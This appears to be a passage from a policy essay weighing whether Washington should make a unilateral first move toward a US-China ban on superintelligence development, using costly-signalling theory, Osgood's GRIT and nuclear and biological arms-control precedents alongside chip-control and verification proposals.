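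Beijing threatened countermeasures but held back. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its restrictions on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American manufacturers need. It could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the suspension lapse. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate day and night with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

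This partly supports McGuire, since Beijing became more eager to talk after Washington tightened the controls. But according to García-Herrero, it wanted to talk about the controls, the one subject McGuire would exclude. No public report suggests that China offered to limit its own AI in return. China also had other reasons to be patient. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a party congress in 2027, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China could still act later and had "many options".

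A few weeks is too short to test whether maximum pressure works, because McGuire expects Beijing to change its mind only after the American lead has grown much wider. If the gap widened through 2027 and Chinese officials began to propose limits on both countries' training runs, that would be good evidence for his theory. If Beijing instead only spent more on chips and prepared to retaliate, his critics would have the better explanation.

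Washington would also have to keep up the pressure for years. On 20 November Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none. But his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured sales, and Trump lobbied NVIDIA to bring back Huang, who has long argued for them. Chinese leaders who expect another reversal have good reason to wait for it before conceding anything.

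## What would an American first move look like, and have such moves worked before?

Washington has reversed its chip policy so often that Beijing has little reason to trust an American offer of restraint. Supporters of a first move think the United States could earn some trust by restraining itself, or publicly offering to, before China commits to anything. Whether that worked would depend on how much the United States gave up and how much of the move Chinese officials could see.

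### How a government makes a promise believable

Beijing can learn almost nothing from an American promise to keep a ban, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. The usual answer in international relations theory is to take an action that a government planning to cheat would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways of doing this. Leaders can sink costs by spending up front on something like mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through punishment by their own public. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledges that real governments do not always fit the model.

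An American gesture should persuade China more if it requires a sacrifice that a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to make. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington would keep a ban, and then see it make a gesture that any sincere government would make. If the gesture requires little sacrifice, a government planning to cheat might make it nine times out of ten, and the Chinese estimate should rise only to 32 per cent. If it requires so much that a cheat would make it one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81 per cent. That is still below the 92 per cent China needed in the earlier bargaining example before it would sign without pressure.

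Governments can use costly signals to reassure a rival as well as to threaten one. Kydd (2000) finds that reassurance can work when trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. An American government that feared superintelligence would accept losing some of its lead to get a ban, while one that mainly wanted to dominate would not. So Beijing can learn about American motives only from a first move that carries some risk for the United States.

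An American first move may not have to be ruinous, though. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed costs that a government commits to paying in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the government can recover them if it does what it promised. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. For AI, a reducible cost might be fitting American data centres with expensive monitoring equipment that would be worth having only if a ban followed.

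*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington during the Cold War, argues that whether American officials believed a signal depended on whether Soviet leaders had put their own political position at risk, for instance by acting against the interests of the military, rather than on how much the country gave up. If Chinese officials judge in the same way, a speech that set Trump against the big AI companies could persuade them more than an expensive measure that the companies quietly welcomed.

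In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different approach called GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that one side starts with concessions small enough to reverse without endangering itself, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds, the first side makes a bigger concession, and if not, it takes its concessions back.

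Osgood also set rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes. A government should announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response. The steps should cover different subjects, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons. The government should keep taking steps for a considerable time, whether or not the other side responds at once and whatever else goes wrong between them.

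Osgood wanted steps small enough to be safe, but Fearon's logic implies that steps that sacrifice little convince nobody. Osgood's last rule partly resolves this, since a government that only wanted applause would probably give up after a few unanswered gestures. Persisting takes patience, and Washington changed its mind about the H20 chip within three months.

### Four possible moves

The moves below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. The 90-day length of the cap is only an example.

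| American move | What Beijing could observe | What Washington would lose | If China did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president says the United States will stop if China stops | The words, and the reaction at home | Some political support | Washington carries on as before |
| Chinese technicians visit a few American data centres | The chips, power use and cabling, and perhaps the work being done | Some secrets about sites and security | The visits end, but China keeps what it learned |
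| A 90-day cap on the size of training runs | Very little without inspections | Up to three months of its lead | The cap lapses, but the months are gone |
| Looser chip controls | Every licence and delivery | Part of its advantage in computing power | Sales stop, but delivered chips keep working |

A presidential statement would not reduce American computing power, because the offer would bind the United States only if China accepted. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow anything to control or stifle SI, so he would have to reverse himself in public, and most of the statement's value would come from that reversal. The statement would commit him only weakly, since few American voters would punish him for withdrawing it later. But unlike Amodei's essay, it would force Beijing to respond. The foreign ministry would have to accept the offer, refuse it or state its terms, and Washington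 would learn something from any of these responses.

Opening data centres to inspection would do more to prepare for a ban. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors who could examine the cabling and measure power and network traffic would therefore have some idea of whether a site was training models or running them. Washington could begin by inviting Chinese technicians to try out such methods at a government site that held no company's secrets. Many politicians would object, with some reason, that this would invite spying. But much of what visitors would see at first is already known, because companies and journalists report publicly on many of the largest sites.

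A cap is the only one of the four moves that restrains American AI development. If the American lead is about six months, a 90-day halt would use up at most half of it, and probably less, because researchers could keep preparing the next run. The cap's level would matter as much as its length. A cap at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would immediately stop all leading American training, while a rule against exceeding the largest run so far would slow American developers far less but be weaker evidence of restraint.

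Beijing would have trouble confirming either version. Satellites can show a large data centre and its power lines, but its heavy electricity use might come from serving customers rather than training models. If American companies released no new models for three months, they might still be training them in private. A cap would therefore be much more convincing if Chinese technicians could visit some sites first. If Washington stopped for 90 days and Chinese companies kept going, American opponents of a ban would cite the episode for years, making a second attempt harder.

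Critics of American policy most often ask for looser chip controls, which Beijing could easily observe. But Beijing could learn little from them about whether Washington would stop its own companies. The H200 offer included a 25 per cent share for the American government, which made it look like a commercial deal, and Beijing hesitated to let its firms buy. McGuire objects to any such help on principle, because the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes.

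How reversible this move is depends on what Washington sells. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas the machines that make them can add to a country's output for much longer. The harm from a mistaken sale would therefore fade if Washington sold chips, but might last if it sold machines. Washington would give up less by promising an amnesty for declared chips now, before any agreement. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so that promise would matter to the owners of many chips.

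### Who do supporters of a ban think should go first?

In MIRI's staged path, the United States and China take every step together, so MIRI does not ask the United States to stop first. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition without saying who should begin. Amodei comes closer to asking for an American first move, but he would pair it with tighter chip controls.

Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could adopt immediately without a treaty, including tracking AI chips, funding research on verification, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. They suggest that Washington work with Beijing on standards for testing whether open models could help someone make biological weapons, and that it share the locations of large data centres with other countries that have sizeable AI industries. They also want governments to avoid anything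 that would make an agreement harder, such as building secret data centres. These steps are about the size Osgood recommended, and none would slow an American company's work on its next model.

In the same list, MIRI recommends keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries, because chips are easier to count when they are made in fewer places. It also recommends coordinating controls so that groups "of concern" cannot easily obtain chips. MIRI therefore does not support loosening chip controls as an opening gesture.

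### What would happen to the chip controls under a ban?

A ban would not end controls on chips, but it would change who ran them and whom they were aimed at.

| Activity | American rules in late 2026 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI chips to China | Licence required; newest chips refused | Tracked, with approval presumed |
| Selling China the machines that make AI chips | Tightly restricted | Needs the agreement of both the United States and China |
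| Selling chips or machines to countries outside the agreement | Depends on the country | Refusal presumed |
| Total output of AI chips | No limit | The two powers may set an annual limit |

The rule on chipmaking machines is the most likely to disappoint Beijing, since Washington could keep refusing to supply them. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The rule applies to every member and covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so China could also block new machines for factories in the United States. American negotiators would probably try to remove that power before signing.

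The draft would also halt production at any factory where inspectors could not track the chips. This rule is formally neutral too, but it could burden Chinese factories more, since they would have to show foreigners manufacturing methods that they developed partly to escape American controls.

The United States and China might be able to control chips jointly, so that China was no longer the target. There is a precedent in nuclear trade. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found a group of supplier countries that agreed on rules for nuclear exports, even though the two had thousands of warheads pointed at each other. China, which Western export controls had restricted for most of the Cold War, joined the group in 2004.

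But each of those governments could already make its own nuclear weapons, so it lost little by controlling exports to others. Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips. If Washington kept most of the production and merely promised to sell, Beijing would be trusting a supplier that has cut it off several times.

Scher and colleagues mention arrangements that would rely less on trust, but leave them out of the draft. The two governments could install switches in each other's large clusters that could permanently shut them down. All new chips could carry a lock that disabled them without regular approval from several governments. Or the members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member left. Any of these would make American control of China mutual, giving Beijing some control over American computing power for the first time.

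The switch is risky because a hacker or an angry president might use it, and hospitals and banks run on some of the same machines. The hardware also doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable government. They think engineers might then add these mechanisms to older chips in one to two years.

It is much less certain whether China would give up the goal of making its own chips in exchange. A mutual switch protects against a sudden cut-off but does nothing for national pride or jobs, and Chinese leaders wanted their own industry before there were any controls. The draft could perhaps accommodate them by counting China among the small group of producers, with inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. The United States would then have to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry,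 which the controls are meant to prevent.

### Kennedy's test pause of 1963

The best-known successful first move came on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy said in a speech at American University in Washington that talks on a nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. He called the pledge "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help to achieve one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* quotes these words and notes that an Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue".

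The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let its newspapers reprint it. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days the two sides had agreed on a hotline. After 12 days of talks in Moscow, negotiators agreed on 25 July to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September.

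Other factors contributed to the speech's impressive results. Shortly before Christmas 1962, Khrushchev had written to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests (American University, *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). The missile crisis had already frightened both men. The United States had also finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, so Kennedy gave up little in the short run, and both countries could go on testing underground.

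An earlier pause in nuclear testing had gone worse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961 after pressure for new tests had built up on both sides, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Rivals can evidently keep up a pause for a while without a treaty, but the pause by itself gives neither government much reason to resist its own generals when they push to resume.

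People who recommend Osgood's scheme, GRIT, often cite 1963 as proof that it works. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports, however, that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, Kennedy followed something like the scheme by accident, so his success doesn't show that governments can carry it out on purpose.

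It also did not last. Bunn lists further mutual steps, including cuts in defence budgets and in the production of material for bombs. But the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode at the time, found that it had begun to stall by autumn. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the Russians had started offering initiatives of their own, which put Washington under pressure to respond. If an American first move on AI succeeded, the president could face the same difficulty. Beijing might reply with a proposal on Taiwan or chips, and the president would have to decide how far to go.

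The most important difference from AI is that everyone could see whether Kennedy kept his word. A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, so he could make his pledge depend on what the Soviets did. If a president promised not to train larger models as long as China did not, neither government would have a reliable way to know whether the other was training them.

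### Moves that the other side did not match, or only seemed to

The United States made a first move on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that it would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did and ordered its stockpile destroyed. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. They also did not want to encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

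Diplomacy followed quickly. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating over chemical and biological weapons together, which would have taken decades, but in March 1971 it accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

Moscow signed the convention and then secretly enlarged its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he visited American sites in December 1991.

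Nixon's decision was still sensible, since the United States gave up only a weapon it did not want. The restraint was genuine, but Soviet scientists did not believe in it because nobody had shown it to them. Training runs might be as easy to hide as laboratories. An American halt that Chinese officials could not see might have as little effect on their programmes as Nixon's decision had on the Soviet one, even if every company obeyed it.

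Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing that Moscow had just finished a round of tests, that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that American weapons needed testing. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

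In the summer of 1986 Gorbachev also let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. For decades Moscow had rejected foreign monitoring as spying. The two governments began formal talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1988 each let the other's experts measure an explosion at its own test site. The moratorium failed to produce the response Gorbachev wanted, but it probably helped with verification work that continued after it ended. Washington could copy that work with little sacrifice by letting scientists from both countries test monitoring equipment at an American data centre before committing to a cap.

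The moratorium lasted 18 months and did the Soviet Union no obvious military harm, because its existing warheads still worked. An 18-month American pause on larger training runs would be far more serious for the United States if China did not join, because on present estimates it would last about a year longer than the American lead.

President George H. W. Bush got a much better response. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, added to them in January 1992. These reductions were among the largest of the nuclear age, and the two sides made them without first negotiating a treaty.

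Bush had his own reasons to move. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet warheads, and allies in Germany no longer wanted weapons that would have exploded on German soil. Gorbachev needed to save money and keep his warheads safe as his country fell apart. Because there were no inspections, Washington never learned exactly how many weapons Russia destroyed, and American officials later complained that Moscow had not fully kept its promises.

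Kennedy and Bush both made offers to leaders who already wanted a similar result, and both gave up things their own forces could spare. Gorbachev in 1985 was dealing with a government that did not want a test ban. On the evidence so far, Xi's attitude to a halt in AI looks more like Reagan's attitude to a test ban than Khrushchev's. A first move now would therefore be more likely to test Chinese intentions than to produce a treaty.

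### How has China responded to restraint by others?

Accounts that praise Kennedy for the 1963 treaty usually give too little attention to China's reaction. China had not yet tested a bomb, and both superpowers had just agreed on a rule that would make testing harder. In July the official Chinese news agency accused Washington of trying to stop China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. In August Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. More than 100 countries eventually signed, but China did not, and it exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

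China had reason to be suspicious of the 1963 test ban treaty. Another State Department *Editorial Note* quotes a prediction that Khrushchev would use the treaty to isolate China, if possible as the only country refusing to cooperate. The stronger countries' restraint did not reassure China, because they stopped only after they had what they needed. In 2026, Hu Xijin described Amodei's slowdown as a cage for Chinese AI.

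China made a first move on the day of that first test, when it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has repeated the promise ever since and asked others to make the same one, which the United States has never done. American planners give China's promise little weight, since China could break it in minutes and nobody could verify beforehand that it would be kept. Chinese leaders might give a presidential statement on AI just as little weight.

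China has long said that the superpowers should cut their nuclear arsenals first. At the United Nations in 1982, it proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which other nuclear countries would join in. By the end of the decade such a cut had become plausible, and Chinese diplomats had begun asking for "drastic" reductions without giving a figure. Washington and Moscow have since reduced their stockpiles by more than three-quarters. China has not joined these cuts and has enlarged its stockpile to more than 600 warheads, by outside estimates. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks as soon as the United States came down to China's level.

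Opponents of an American first move can fairly cite this as a case of China changing its conditions. A Chinese diplomat would reply, correctly, that the two larger arsenals are still several times the size of China's, and that the United States has built missile defences in the meantime. Beijing wants rough equality before it accepts limits, so partial reductions by a stronger country do not satisfy it. For AI, this suggests that a 90-day American cap would get polite approval and little else, unless Beijing expected it to lead to a ban that did not leave China behind.

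The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the most encouraging case, but also a warning. The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992 and then extended a unilateral moratorium. China carried out seven more tests between October 1993 and July 1996, apparently to finish developing its newer warheads, before announcing its own moratorium. It signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the same day as the United States.

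The American halt to nuclear testing may have helped persuade China to stop, by making it embarrassing to be almost the only country still testing. But China stopped when its programme was ready, nearly four years after the United States. If Beijing treated an American AI pause the same way, Chinese companies would use the time to catch up before China signed a ban. Some supporters of a ban might accept that, because they fear superintelligence whoever builds it. Washington presumably would not, and with a lead of about six months it could not wait four years.

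The treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries, including the United States and China, have ratified it. The US Senate voted it down by 51 to 48 in October 1999. China, which signed when the United States did in 1996, has not ratified it either, and most observers think it is waiting for the United States. Beijing therefore seems to have matched American behaviour on this treaty fairly closely. American officials have raised doubts about activity at the Chinese test site, but neither government openly tested a nuclear weapon for a quarter of a century after signing. A worldwide network of sensors, set up under the treaty, monitors for explosions and makes large-scale cheating difficult.

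### Would the next president keep the promise?

The 1999 Senate vote also showed Beijing that an American president cannot always get a treaty he has signed ratified. Two later decisions showed that a president can abandon agreements made by a predecessor.

The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 by a large majority. The treaty let either side leave with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, without a vote in Congress, because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The United States left in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. China was not a party to the ABM Treaty but had benefited from it, because its small arsenal could deter the United States only as long as American defences stayed weak.

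China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran limited its nuclear work and admitted inspectors, and in return the other governments lifted sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate. Trump abandoned it in May 2018, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was staying within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

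Scher and colleagues cite both the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents for how governments enforce limits on dangerous technology. A Chinese official might conclude instead that a country can accept inspections, keep its side of a deal and still be bombed by the United States, which left the deal. China is far more powerful than Iran and has less reason to fear the same treatment. But the example still gives it a reason to distrust a draft agreement that relies on American inspectors and permits attacks on data centres.

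Under the MIRI draft, a member that leaves must give up its large chip clusters. This rule would tie American hands in Fearon's sense, because an administration that wanted to return to the race would lose the clusters it needed. But someone would have to make the United States hand them over. Sanctions might not be enough, and no Chinese leader could lightly threaten to bomb American data centres. The mutual switches would tie American hands better, because China could shut down the clusters without American cooperation.

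Since that hardware is probably years away, the strongest commitment available now is a law, which a president could not drop on his own. Congress could, for example, pass a cap on training that took effect only once China had adopted the same limit and both countries had begun inspections. The law would not restrict American companies until then, but it would show that support for a ban did not depend on one man. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.
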